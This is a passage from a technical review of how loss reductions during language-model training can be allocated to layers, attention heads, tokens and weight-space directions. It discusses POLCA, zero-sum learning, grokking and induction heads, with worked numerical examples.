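During the copying phase, the value matrices in layers 0 to 2 had the strongest copy-promoting scores. In the later phase, six groups in layers 6 to 9 had the strongest copy-suppressing scores: the query and key matrices of layer 9, the key and value matrices of layer 8, and the second MLP matrices of layers 6 and 7.

Körner and colleagues tested both sets by doubling or halving the weights. Doubling the value matrices in layers 0 to 2 almost tripled copying in the final model. Halving them reduced exact copies of the source word from 2,203 to 964 and lowered translation accuracy by less than four percentage points, mostly on words for which copying gives the right answer. This is good evidence that these matrices affect whether the model copies. They still mattered at the end of training, even though their main effect on learning came early.

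The results for layers 6 to 9 were less clear. Doubling and halving these weights both made the model copy more from the examples. If the weights simply suppressed copying, doubling them should have reduced it. In the first half of training, both changes also reduced copying of the source word. From about 20 billion tokens, doubling increased source-word copying and halving had little effect. Körner and colleagues suggest that these weights mainly control where the model copies from.

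The scaling test may explain part of the difference. Doubling a value matrix doubles the heads' output and leaves their attention within that layer unchanged. Doubling both the query and key matrices, as in layer 9, multiplies the attention scores by four and makes attention much more concentrated. Halving both divides the scores by four and spreads attention out. Either change could disrupt a head that depends on attending to one particular word, regardless of its role in copying.

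The scores also leave out optimiser history, because the simulated sentences appear only in the current batch. Körner and colleagues included history when they split the effect of the real training data on translation. In that analysis, attention and MLP layers had similar influence at first, and attention gained relative influence after about 5 billion tokens. EuroLLM-1.7B showed a similar shift, but only after far more training. One analysis used a word translation loss and the other a general text loss, so the shifts may not be the same event.

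None of these results identifies a specific head. The value matrices in layers 0 to 2 contain 24 sets of shared value weights, and the copying effect could come from one set or from all of them.

### No head-by-head record so far

No published study seems to have tracked signed loss allocations for individual heads through training. *ExPLAIND* came close with its modular-addition transformer, which has one attention layer with four heads, but it reported results only for the layer's input and output matrices. Tracking heads would need little storage. Pythia-1B has 128 heads, so saving one number for each head's query, key, value and output weights would take 512 numbers per step. Most of the computation goes into the gradients, which a study of whole layers already needs.

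Several other measures follow individual heads, but they don't measure how updates to a head's weights change the loss. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) multiplies each head's output by the gradient of the loss with respect to that output and takes the absolute value. Repeating this at every epoch tracks the head's importance during training, but the absolute value removes the sign, which would show whether strengthening the head's output would raise or lower the loss. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) can keep the sign, and counts a head as helpful if making its output slightly stronger would lower the loss on the next token. This describes the head's output at fixed weights, so a head can count as helpful even if the latest update to its weights raised the loss.

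Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, followed the 16 heads of a small attention-only transformer during training. They held the rest of the network fixed, made many small random changes to one head's weights, and measured how much the loss rose on average. They interpret this average rise as the head's complexity. The heads' curves started out alike and then diverged, and grouping them by shape sorted the heads by function, such as induction or attending to the previous token. At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly the same complexity on general text, but one had a much higher value on computer code. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) studies the heads of the same model using a different measure, susceptibility. Neither measure gives a head's share of the fall in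 loss.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) restricts gradients to one head's weights, as loss change allocation does when applied to a single head. It uses these gradients to estimate which training examples promote the head's function, measured, for example, by its induction score, rather than how changes to the head's weights affected the loss.

Individual heads may be the wrong unit for allocating loss change, even when the record for every head is complete. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks attention weights into components with specialised functions and finds that these components usually span several heads. It examines attention to the previous token, for example, a behaviour researchers often assign to a single head. If several heads learn such a behaviour together, each head's allocation includes only part of the resulting reduction in loss,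 mixed with the effects of everything else that head is learning.

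## Splitting the loss by example and by direction in weight space

When several attention heads learn a behaviour together, their weights move along a direction in weight space that spans those heads. Loss change allocation can assign changes in loss to such directions instead of to single parameters. It can also split the change in each example's loss instead of the change in the average loss over a dataset. Both approaches can reveal abrupt learning that is not visible in the overall loss curve.

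### How abrupt drops add up to a smooth curve

Suppose one part of the loss follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

$$\ell(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{(t-m)/100}}$$

Here $t$ is the training step and $m$ is the midpoint of the drop. The curve stays near 1, falls from 0.9 to 0.1 within about 440 steps, and then stays near zero. If two such parts have midpoints at steps 1,000 and 3,000, their sum shows two clear drops. If the midpoints are at 1,000 and 1,200, the sum shows only one drop, which is steepest at step 1,100, between the two real drops. The sum of many drops spaced 200 steps apart falls at a rate that is constant to within about 0.2%. If the drops become rarer as training goes on, the sum flattens like an ordinary loss curve.

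Real language models seem to behave similarly. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracks the loss on individual tokens during the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A token's loss typically stayed flat, dropped over a short interval, then flattened again. The drops had similar shapes but came at very different times, many early and few late, and this spread of times was enough to reproduce how fast the validation loss fell. The loss on a given token also dropped at a similar time in runs with different random seeds, so optimiser noise can't be the main reason for the timing.

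In a further test, they gave a smaller model more of the text whose tokens it was expected to learn between steps 2,000 and 3,800. Its validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mix.

Wang and colleagues fitted a single sigmoid to each token's loss curve, which can identify only one main drop. A token may depend on several skills that the model learns at different times, in which case its loss curve can hide the separate changes, just as the average loss curve does.

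### When gains on some tokens cost others

Averaging the loss over tokens also hides changes that cancel out. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 14 to 472 million parameters. On log-log axes, each loss curve was close to two straight lines that met at roughly step 5,000. For the 144-million-parameter model, doubling the number of steps lowered the loss by about 14% before the bend and by less than 2% after it.

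They attribute the slowdown to what they call zero-sum learning, in which the model can improve on some tokens only by getting worse on others. If $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in loss on token $i$, they measure the cancellation as

$$D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta\ell_i\right|}{\sum_i |\Delta\ell_i|}$$

If the losses on four tokens change by −0.5, −0.3, +0.4 and +0.2, the sum is −0.2 but the absolute changes add up to 1.4, so $D$, which measures cancellation, is 0.86. The size of the average loss change equals the average absolute change per token times $1-D$. Progress can therefore slow because token losses move less or because more of their movement cancels. Around the bend in the loss curve, the average absolute change fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which alone would slow progress by a factor of 1.5, while $D$ rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which alone would slow it by a factor of ten.

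This is good evidence that the models had not finished learning most tokens, but it doesn't explain why the gradients for different tokens came into conflict. Near a minimum of the average loss, the average gradient approaches zero even if the gradients for individual tokens are still large, so any model that settles there will show strong cancellation.

Mircea and colleagues compare models of different sizes by writing the first-order loss change as the product of the update's size, the gradient's size and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, much as Eichin and colleagues did for memorised text. Larger models improved faster at the very start mainly because their gradients were larger. By step 32, they already had most of the advantage they would have at the bend in the loss curve.

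When examples have opposing gradients, the gradients partly cancel in the average. Suppose two tokens have gradients (3, 1) and (−3, 1). Each gradient has a length of about 3.2, but their average, (0, 1), has a length of 1. If the parameters move by (0.1, −0.1), the loss rises by 0.2 on the first token and falls by 0.4 on the second, so the average loss falls by 0.1. The first parameter's allocation is +0.3 for the first token and −0.3 for the second, so its allocation for the average loss is zero even though its movement affected the loss on both tokens.

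After the bend, first-order estimates of the loss change on single tokens correlated almost perfectly with the actual changes. This supports using gradients to explain the cancellation, but it is a weak check on the estimated total change. When 95% of the movement cancels, the average loss changes by only a twentieth as much as a typical token's loss. If every token's estimate were off by that amount in the same direction, the estimated total would double or fall to zero without affecting the correlation. However, curvature along the update direction was falling around the bend, so overshooting is an unlikely cause of the slowdown.

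The main results compare step $t$ with step $2t$, but shorter intervals gave more cancellation. After a single update, cancellation on held-out text was close to its maximum well before the bend. Mircea and colleagues leave open how to reconcile the single-step and long-run results.

*LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) reports a related pattern at the start of training on time series. In randomly initialised models, the average cosine similarity between gradients for different examples stayed near zero until somewhere between steps 64 and 256, when the loss began to fall. Models pretrained on language had aligned gradients from the first step and improved immediately. The paper calls alignment a prerequisite for learning, but the shared timing alone can't establish that.

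### POLCA: one token and one direction at a time

Kangaslahti and colleagues split the loss by token and by direction at once. Their method, projection-oriented loss change allocation (POLCA), works as follows.

1. At regular checkpoints, find the direction in which the average training loss curves most, which is the top eigenvector of the Hessian. Leave out any overlap with the directions found earlier, so that all of them are at right angles.
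2. For each token $x$ and direction $b$, multiply the slope of the token's loss along $b$ by the distance the parameters moved along $b$: $\langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$.
3. Add a curvature correction, $\tfrac12\lambda_t(x,b)\,\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle^2$, where $\lambda_t(x,b)$ is the curvature of the token's loss along $b$.
4. Add up the results over time. This gives a cumulative allocation, which the paper calls the projected loss, for every token along every direction.
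5. Discard directions along which the average projected loss rose over the run. For each remaining direction, discard the tokens whose projected loss rose.
6. For each direction separately, group tokens whose curves have similar shapes, leaving out those that fit no group. A token can belong to different groups in different directions.

In the two-parameter example, the loss change can be split by direction instead of by parameter. At (0.5, 0.5), the Hessian has one eigenvector along which $a$ and $b$ increase together, with a curvature of −0.25, and another along which $a$ increases and $b$ decreases, with a curvature of 0.75.

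| Direction | Slope | Movement | First-order term | Curvature term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ rise together | −0.530 | 0.566 | −0.3000 | −0.0400 |
| $a$ rises and $b$ falls | 0 | 0.141 | 0 | +0.0075 |

The four terms add up to −0.3325, the same second-order total as before. Unlike the split by parameter, this one needs no rule for dividing the interaction of −0.075 between $a$ and $b$, because eigenvectors of the Hessian don't interact to second order. In a real run this holds only near the checkpoint that supplied the Hessian, and only for the average loss. POLCA starts with the direction of highest curvature, which is a risk because in this example that direction contributed nothing to the fall in loss.

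Measuring the curvature separately for every token would cost too much, so POLCA scales the average curvature by the ratio of two slope changes:

$$\lambda_t(x,b) \approx \lambda_t(X,b)\,\frac{\langle b,\, g_{t+1}(x)-g_t(x)\rangle}{\langle b,\, g_{t+1}(X)-g_t(X)\rangle}$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the gradient for one token and $g_t(X)$ is the gradient for the whole dataset. The derivation assumes that $b$ is also an eigenvector of each token's Hessian, which the paper considers unlikely. The formula is more reasonable than this assumption suggests, because if the average slope changes as its curvature predicts, the corrected allocation is the movement times the mean of the token's slopes at the start and end, which is the trapezoid rule.

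The correction seems to make little difference in practice. The paper describes the curves with and without it as very similar. Its table lists a cosine similarity of 0.0005 and a distance of 0.99987, but the two values are presumably swapped.

### Learning to carry

The main test used a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Kangaslahti and colleagues tracked 5,000 output digits from 1,250 sums. Some digits require a carry. In 457 + 268, for instance, the units add to 15, so the tens digit includes an extra 1.

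Grouping the digits by their ordinary loss curves mostly recovered their positions, because the model learned the thousands, hundreds, tens and units at different times. It did not separate digits with a carry from those without. The purest group was 51.4% carries, which is little better than chance for tens and hundreds digits, since 45% and 49.5% of them receive a carry if the digits are random. With POLCA, the purest group was 97.3% carries and included 73.6% of the carry digits that the algorithm had assigned to a group.

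The researchers also counted groups with a hidden breakthrough, meaning one that comes after step 1,000, when the average loss has levelled off. They date the breakthrough in a curve $f$ to the step that maximises

$$[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)] - [f(t)-f(t-\Delta)]$$

with $\Delta$ set to 100 steps.

| What the researchers grouped | Highest share of carries in a group | Share of groups with a hidden breakthrough |
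|---|---|---|
| Loss on each token | 0.514 | 0 |
| Change in loss on each token | 0.524 | 0 |
| Squared slope along POLCA's directions | 0.664 | 0.284 |
| Allocation to single parameters | 0.792 | 0.019 |
| POLCA without the curvature correction | 0.948 | 0.307 |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 0.355 |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 0.031 |
| POLCA with checkpoints in random order | 0.856 | 0.304 |

The formula as printed finds the start of a breakthrough, as the paper describes, only for a rising score such as accuracy. For a falling loss, it is largest where a drop levels off, so some of the hidden breakthroughs may have begun before step 1,000. The formula also sets no minimum size for a breakthrough, so it returns a date for every curve, however smooth. However, the low figure for random directions makes it unlikely that small fluctuations account for the whole result.

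The comparison with parameter-wise allocation is less informative than it looks because it used only the 50 parameters, out of 9 million, with the largest values at the end of training, and a parameter's final size is a poor indicator of its allocation. It also left out sums over heads or layers, which most analysts would want.

Random directions produced a group that was 90.2% carries, so most of the gain in purity doesn't depend on the Hessian. Part of the gain may come from the fact that POLCA's score is the best from groupings along as many as 50 directions, whereas the ordinary loss curves provide only one grouping. The Hessian matters much more for finding late breakthroughs, where random directions did about a tenth as well.

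Discarding tokens could also raise the purity. On average, POLCA dropped 2,361 of the 5,000 tokens for each direction because their projected loss had risen. If movement along a direction helps with carries and hurts other digits, this filter alone would leave mostly carries. It also removes the cancellation that Mircea and colleagues measured, so the groups include the tokens whose loss fell with a movement but not those whose loss rose. Repeating the analysis without the filter would show how much the grouping itself contributes to the purity.

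Kangaslahti and colleagues tried several ways of choosing directions, kept the one that worked best on the arithmetic task, and tuned the grouping algorithm on the same task. The 97.3% is therefore probably higher than one should expect on a new problem.

### Grammar in Wikipedia text

The second experiment used a three-layer model with 40 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia, and followed 12,600 tokens. Of 30 directions, the researchers discarded four because the average loss had risen along them. In 22 of the other 26, at least one group had a simple grammatical description based on the parts of speech of the token and the three before it.

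In one group of examples, the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The projected loss on these tokens dropped suddenly, while their ordinary loss fell smoothly. Another direction separated noun phrases that rename something, as in "my neighbour, a plumber", from similar phrases that don't, such as items in a list. As the curve for one of these two groups fell, the other rose, although the falls were generally larger. This looks like a small case of zero-sum learning, in which the model gets better at one construction and worse at a similar one.

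Grouping by ordinary loss curves found only one fairly simple skill, continuing multi-token nouns, and no breakthroughs except very early in training.

Unlike the carrying experiment, this one has no known correct answers to check the groups against. The researchers refined the descriptions by hand after reading the ten examples nearest the centre of each group, and the filter removed more than half of the tokens for each direction. The groups are plausible skills, but it is unclear how many equally plausible ones another set of directions would produce.

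### Are these the right directions?

The case for using high-curvature directions goes back to *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, 2018). If the gradient lies mostly in the few directions where the loss curves most, learning may happen mainly in those directions too.

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested this in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* by changing the updates. They trained small networks, including a transformer, until almost all of the gradient lay in the top directions, which they recomputed at every step. As in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, training stalled when they kept only the part of each update in those directions, and worked as well as before when they removed that part. The result wasn't limited to the end of training, since one network had reached only 53% accuracy when they made the switch.

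They explain the result with the loss $\tfrac12(1000x^2+y^2)$. At the point (0.01, 0.5), the gradient is (10, 0.5), which points almost entirely along $x$, but the $x$ term contributes only 0.05 to the loss and the $y$ term contributes 0.125. Minibatch noise keeps pushing $x$ slightly off its minimum, and because the curvature along $x$ is high, even a small displacement produces a large gradient. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for quadratic losses, some step sizes make movement in the steep directions raise the loss on average while movement in the flat directions lowers it.

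Kangaslahti and colleagues cite Song and colleagues' finding and expect their very top eigenvectors to reflect oscillation, so they discard directions along which the loss rose. They also keep each direction for the whole run, and one that is steep at a single checkpoint may be flat at others and carry lasting movement. But the filter can't recover useful flat directions that never entered the set. The set has only fifty directions in a space of 9 million dimensions, so their contributions need not add up to the total loss change, and the paper doesn't report how much of it they cover.

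The chosen directions also depend on how large the weights are. Many networks normalise the values that come out of a weight matrix, so multiplying the matrix by a constant doesn't affect the predictions. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, show that halving such weights quadruples the curvature within them. POLCA could therefore pick a direction in a layer because weight decay had shrunk that layer's weights, even if the layer had learned nothing new.

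In larger language models, the directions of highest curvature may give little information about attention. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, examined the Hessian of a 150-million-parameter model. The largest curvatures often formed a separate group whose size depended on the vocabulary, and the output matrix dominated this group. If a method adds one top direction per checkpoint, all of its directions could come from that matrix.

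Gradients might supply better directions. *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories* (2026) looked for directions linked to the features a network was forming. When a network learned several tasks at once, directions taken from the optimiser's updates were no more informative than random ones. Splitting the gradients by task before extracting directions gave useful ones for every task. The paper cautions that these directions indicate where features form but are not their only possible cause. The approach requires knowing the tasks in advance, whereas POLCA is meant to discover them.

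### Dividing a direction among layers

A direction in weight space has an entry for every parameter, so it usually spans many layers. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) measures where the top Hessian directions of a small transformer lie by adding up the squared entries in each weight matrix. The squared entries of a unit direction add up to 1, so each sum is that matrix's share of the direction. These shares don't measure how much each matrix contributes to the loss change, because they are never negative and don't depend on the gradient or on how the weights moved.

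The contribution of direction $b$ can instead be divided with the ordinary allocation formula. The part of the step that follows $b$ is $\langle b,\delta\rangle\, b$, where $\delta$ is the whole movement. Treating this part as if it were a step of its own gives layer $l$ a first-order allocation of

$$\langle b_l, g_l\rangle\,\langle b,\delta\rangle$$

where $b_l$ and $g_l$ are the entries of the direction and the gradient that belong to the layer. One could also divide the movement instead of the slope, which gives $\langle b,g\rangle\,\langle b_l,\delta_l\rangle$.

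These rules can even disagree about the sign. In an example with two layers of one weight each, the gradient is (−1, 0.5), the weights move by (0.3, 0.1) and the direction is (0.8, 0.6). The slope along this direction is −0.5 and the movement along it is 0.3, so its contribution is −0.15. The last two columns add the contribution of the perpendicular direction, (0.6, −0.8).

| Rule | Layer 1, first direction | Layer 2, first direction | Layer 1, both directions | Layer 2, both directions |
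|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the slope | −0.24 | +0.09 | −0.30 | +0.05 |
| Divide the movement | −0.12 | −0.03 | −0.30 | +0.05 |
| Squared entries | −0.096 | −0.054 | −0.132 | −0.118 |

The ordinary allocations are −0.30 for layer 1 and +0.05 for layer 2. Dividing the slope or the movement recovers them when all directions are included, but using squared entries does not. Dividing the slope is easier to interpret because it gives the effect each layer would have had if the parameters had moved only along $b$. With POLCA's incomplete set of directions, neither dividing the slope nor dividing the movement would recover a layer's full allocation.

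Kangaslahti and colleagues mention that splitting the loss by direction could help find where in the weights a breakthrough occurs, but their results group tokens and do not show which layers or heads the directions involve. Dividing the slope by layer would require no extra gradients, because POLCA already multiplies each token's gradient by the direction, entry by entry, and could save each layer's sum before adding the sums together.

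## Whether a burst of allocated loss locates a transition

POLCA's hidden breakthroughs show that a model can improve abruptly on some groups of examples, but not which part of the network changed. An allocation burst suggests where the change happened. For example, if one head's allocation grows tenfold just as a model starts to copy repeated text, that head may have learned to copy. This inference needs testing, because a burst can also appear in a component that did nothing new, and a component that made the transition possible may have no burst.

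### A claim that can fail

The claim to test is that the component that changes function accounts for a larger share of the fall in loss during a transition than before or after it. This increase must also be larger than those at other, arbitrarily chosen times.

The claim is about shares because raw allocations rise and fall together. If the loss starts falling ten times faster and every component's allocation grows tenfold, every component has a burst and none stands out. But percentages of the net loss change behave badly when some components hurt. With allocations of −0.30, −0.10 and +0.38, the net change is −0.02, and the first component accounts for 1,500% of it. Dividing by the sum of absolute allocations avoids this:

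$$q_c(W) = \frac{-A_c(W)}{\sum_k |A_k(W)|}$$

Here $A_c(W)$ is the allocation to component $c$ summed over a window of steps $W$. The share $q_c$ lies between −1 and 1 and is positive for a component that helps. In the example, the first component's share is 0.38. If $W$ covers the transition, and $B$ and $F$ are windows of the same length before and after it, the size of the burst is

$$D_c = q_c(W) - \tfrac12\big[q_c(B) + q_c(F)\big]$$

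These formulas are a proposal, not a published standard. Shares of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.12 give a burst of 0.29, while a steady drift from 0.10 to 0.20 to 0.30 gives zero. A lasting shift, such as EuroLLM's from MLP layers to attention, fails the test because the share does not fall back.

To find out how large a burst can arise by chance, one can keep the allocations fixed and recompute $D_c$ as if the transition had happened at other steps. The true date has to come from a separate measurement, such as accuracy on a task, because dating the transition by the largest burst will always place a burst there.

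### Grokking in modular addition

The best evidence that a record of influence can locate a transition comes from the small transformer that *ExPLAIND* trained on addition modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 4,000 sums, and the researchers tested it on 2,000 others. By about step 800 it had memorised nearly all the training sums, but its test accuracy was still close to zero. Test accuracy then climbed, reaching 100% at step 1,939. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

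*ExPLAIND* split the network's predictions by layer throughout training. Influence peaked first in the decoder, the matrix that produces the answer, while the network was memorising. It peaked next in the attention and MLP layers, then again in the decoder. The embeddings had little influence until the network began to form a general solution. At the end of training their influence was still rising slightly, while that of every other layer was falling.

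The researchers then tested the middle layers directly. They copied the finished network's attention layer and first MLP matrix into a new network, left everything else random, and trained it. The new network generalised within 200 steps and skipped the memorisation phase. Copying only the attention layer had the same effect. Weights from earlier checkpoints also led to fast generalisation, though final accuracy was slightly lower. They also put finished layers into half-trained networks. The finished embeddings, second MLP matrix and decoder raised accuracy by more than 15%, while other combinations lowered it.

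*ExPLAIND* concludes that a general solution formed in the middle layers and that the outer layers later aligned with it. The experiments support this account, but they also show that where a transition appears to happen depends heavily on which training steps are examined. Someone who looked only at the last few hundred steps, when influence was shifting to the embeddings, would place the transition in the outer layers. Yet the attention layer, whose influence had peaked earlier, was enough to make a new network generalise.

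The transplants may also have worked partly because of the size of the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that controlling the size of the initial weights can induce or eliminate grokking. The finished layers had been trained with strong weight decay, which removed 0.4% of each weight per step. At that rate, a weight that received no gradient would halve in about 173 steps. Transplanting the same weights in shuffled order would show how much of the effect comes from their size alone.

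As evidence for the claim about loss, the peaks have a more basic limitation. They measure importance, which *ExPLAIND* defines for a layer as

$$\bar\Psi = \sum_x \sum_j |\Psi_{x,j}|$$

where $\Psi_{x,j}$ is the layer's influence on output $j$ for input $x$. A layer that raises the right answer's score by 2 on one sum and lowers it by 2 on another gets an importance of 4 from those two outputs. The peaks therefore show when a layer changed the predictions most, but the layer could have been making them worse. *ExPLAIND* also describes the order of the peaks in a single run, without comparing it with shifted dates.

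The same method can split changes in loss while keeping their signs, as it did for EuroLLM, so it should be feasible to repeat the grokking analysis on loss. The analysis would have to use the loss on the test sums. If the training loss is already down to 0.01 nats when memorisation ends, all later allocations of training loss can add up to a fall of at most 0.01 nats, however much the network changes inside. On the test sums, raising the probability of the right answer from 0.1% to 99% lowers the loss by 6.9 nats.

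### Preparation that receives no allocation

A component can be essential to a transition and still be allocated none of the fall in loss. In the two-parameter model with loss $L = \tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, the parameters can go from (0, 0) to (1, 1) by moving $a$ first and then $b$. While $a$ moves, $b$ is zero, so the slope with respect to $a$, $b(ab-1)$, is also zero and $a$ is allocated nothing. When $b$ then moves to 1, it is allocated the whole −0.5, although moving $b$ would not have changed the loss if $a$ had stayed at zero. The burst in $b$ correctly shows which parameter was moving when the loss fell, but it doesn't show that the fall also depended on the earlier change in $a$.

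Since the slope for $a$ is zero, something other than the gradient of this loss has to move $a$. Minibatch noise would not be enough, because if each example had its own target $y_i$, that example's slope for $a$ would be $b(ab-y_i)$, which is still zero when $b$ is zero. Momentum could move $a$ if $b$ had recently been nonzero. With the $\beta_1$ of 0.98 in the grokking experiment, a gradient keeps half its original weight after 34 steps. Weight decay could bring $a$ down from 2 to 1 but could not raise it from zero.

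Adam can produce nearly the same result when $b$ is small but not zero. At $b = 0.01$, the slope for $a$ is only about −0.01, but Adam moves parameters with tiny slopes almost as fast as others. Moving $a$ from 0 to 1 would lower the loss by 0.01, and moving $b$ afterwards would lower it by 0.49. This requires $b$ to stay still while $a$ moves, for example because $b$ has a lower learning rate.

If a component of a language model starts preparing for a later ability before this lowers the loss, the most likely reason is that the component has another use. Wang and colleagues measured the complexity of attention heads and found that the two heads that became previous-token heads had first predicted common short phrases. Previous-token heads formed in the stage before induction heads. An allocation of the loss change on general text would show how much these heads lowered the loss by predicting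 phrases. On repeated random sequences, the allocation might attribute very little to them for learning to mark the previous token, because no induction head could use the marks yet.

Even when both parameters move all the time, the one that is further ahead receives less. Under gradient descent with tiny steps, the allocation to each parameter is proportional to its squared slope, so $a$'s share of every decrease in this loss is

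$$\frac{b^2}{a^2+b^2}$$

If $a$ is three times as large as $b$, it receives only a tenth of the decrease.

The test on shares can fail completely when the components advance together. Singh and colleagues used a toy model whose output is a product of three parts to explain why induction heads appear suddenly. If each part is a single number, the loss is $\tfrac12(abc-1)^2$. When all three start at 0.1, gradient descent with tiny steps takes 8.1 units of time to lower the loss from 0.499 to 0.383 and another 1.4 units to lower it to 0.037. Each part receives exactly one third of the decrease at every moment. The transition needs all three parts, and each has a burst in its raw allocation, but $D_c$ is zero for each.

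Singh and colleagues found something similar in their two-layer transformer. Their technique, clamping, holds chosen internal values at their ideal settings from the start of training. The drop in loss lasted about 200,000 iterations in the ordinary network and about 75,000 when they supplied a perfect first layer, which marks each position with the one before it. When they supplied everything needed to find the right position, the loss fell smoothly as the network learned to copy. Barez and colleagues point out that in this setting, a method that assigns a transition to components may find only gradual change and still be correct. A missing burst is therefore weak evidence that a component did not change.

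### Bursts with other causes

False positives are easier to produce. Lan and colleagues found that layers tend to make their largest gains on the same steps, so a burst that lasts only a few steps often appears across the network. Using shares removes the part common to all components, but not the effect of oscillation. Suppose a parameter alternately lowers and raises the loss by 0.05 as it swings across a valley. Its allocations sum to zero over ten steps, but can sum to −0.05 over eleven. Windows should therefore be much longer than a swing, and moving their ends by a few steps should not change the result.

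A change in the learning rate can alter the shares even if every component keeps its function. To second order, following the slope reduces the loss in proportion to the learning rate, while curvature raises it in proportion to the learning rate squared. Suppose two layers each reduce the loss by 1.0 through the slope term, and curvature offsets 0.2 of this in the first layer and 0.6 in the second. The net reductions are 0.8 and 0.4, so the first layer's share is 67%. If the learning rate is halved while the slope and curvature stay the same, the net reductions become 0.45 and 0.35, and the first layer's share falls to 56%.

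| Learning rate | Net gain, layer 1 | Net gain, layer 2 | Share of layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.40 | 33% |
| Halved | 0.45 | 0.35 | 44% |

Layer 2's share rises by 11 percentage points only because the steps are shorter.

The best-known transition overlaps with a change in learning rate. In the small models of Olsson and colleagues, the learning rate rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens, and the transition came between about 1 and 3 billion. They found no scheduled change that explained the transition, and a gradual warm-up is unlikely to create induction heads. But the warm-up could easily shift allocations between layers while the heads were forming. A reduction in weight decay at about 5 billion tokens, after the transition, slightly bent all the loss curves at that point. A test of localisation should hold learning rate and weight decay constant from well before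 the transition until well after it.

### What other head-level measures detect

The refined local learning coefficient, the complexity measure that Wang and colleagues developed, can detect some of the preparation that an allocation misses. For one attention head, they estimate it as

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\big)$$

Here $w^*$ stands for the current weights, $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ samples, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss limits the random changes. The average is over randomly altered versions of the head's weights, and versions with lower loss are more likely. In theory, the coefficient is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the tolerated excess loss is halved.

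For a single parameter, the curvature of the loss is a rough substitute. In the two-parameter model, this curvature is $b^2$ along $a$ and $a^2$ along $b$. The table shows how the measures change when $a$ moves from 0 to 1 and $b$ follows.

| Measure | After $a$ has moved | After $b$ has moved |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation to $a$ during the move | 0 | 0 |
| Allocation to $b$ during the move | 0 | −0.5 |
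| Curvature along $a$ | 0 | 1 |
| Curvature along $b$ | 1 | 1 |
| Rise in loss if $a$ is set to zero | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rise in loss if $b$ is set to zero | 0 | 0.5 |

The curvature along $b$ rises before $b$ has moved, because the preparation in $a$ has made the loss sensitive to $b$. The curvature along $a$ rises after $a$ has stopped moving. A rise in one component's sensitivity can therefore show that it has started to work together with another component, but not that its own weights changed. A nonzero allocation does show that they changed, since a component that stays still always receives zero.

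The estimate of the learning coefficient also assumes that the network is at a local minimum of the loss, which is rarely true during training. Halfway through the example, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the slope along $b$ is steep. Applying the formula to $b$ there, with Wang and colleagues' settings, gives −3.6, although the true coefficient can't be negative. The estimate is negative because the random changes drift downhill and lower the loss instead of raising it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the values may not be accurate for transformers, but they expect the order of the heads to be right.

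In their two-layer model, the coefficient peaked on computer code several thousand steps later for one induction head than for the other. They confirmed the delay by removing each head in turn and tracking the in-context learning that remained. The earlier head stood out clearly in ablation scores over training, but the later one was harder to distinguish from the rest. Barez and colleagues caution that most evidence for the coefficient comes from matching its changes to known events after training, and that nobody has yet used it to predict a transition.

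Attention-pattern scores measure function more directly. But the prefix-matching score that Olsson and colleagues used for induction heads measures only where a head attends, not what it does with the token it finds. In their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads scored well on prefix matching but lowered the probability of the token they found. In a six-layer model with MLP blocks, removing one induction head had the opposite of the usual effect on in-context learning. The attention score should therefore be paired with a copying score. Chen and colleagues use a suitable one for induction heads, the head's direct contribution to the score of the token it should copy.

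Heads can also develop different attention patterns without learning anything that generalises. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) analysed a simplified attention layer that has to find the one informative token in a sequence of noise. With little data and weak regularisation, its heads differed only because they had fitted accidental features of the training examples. With more data, the heads aligned with real features of the informative token, and the test error changed abruptly. An allocation computed on held-out data would distinguish the two cases, because fitting accidental features does not lower the held-out loss.

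### A test on induction heads

Induction heads are the best place to test the claim, since researchers can date their formation without using allocations and can make it come earlier or later. The two-layer attention-only model that Wang and colleagues studied is well suited to this test. It has about 3 million parameters and eight heads per layer, and it trained for 50,000 steps on batches of 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens. Allocating the loss at every step would triple the computation, but the total would still be small. If the claim is right, each head in the run with two induction heads should have its own burst, several thousand steps apart. This prediction is particularly demanding because anything that affects the whole network at once, such as a change in the learning rate, would tend to produce bursts at the same time.

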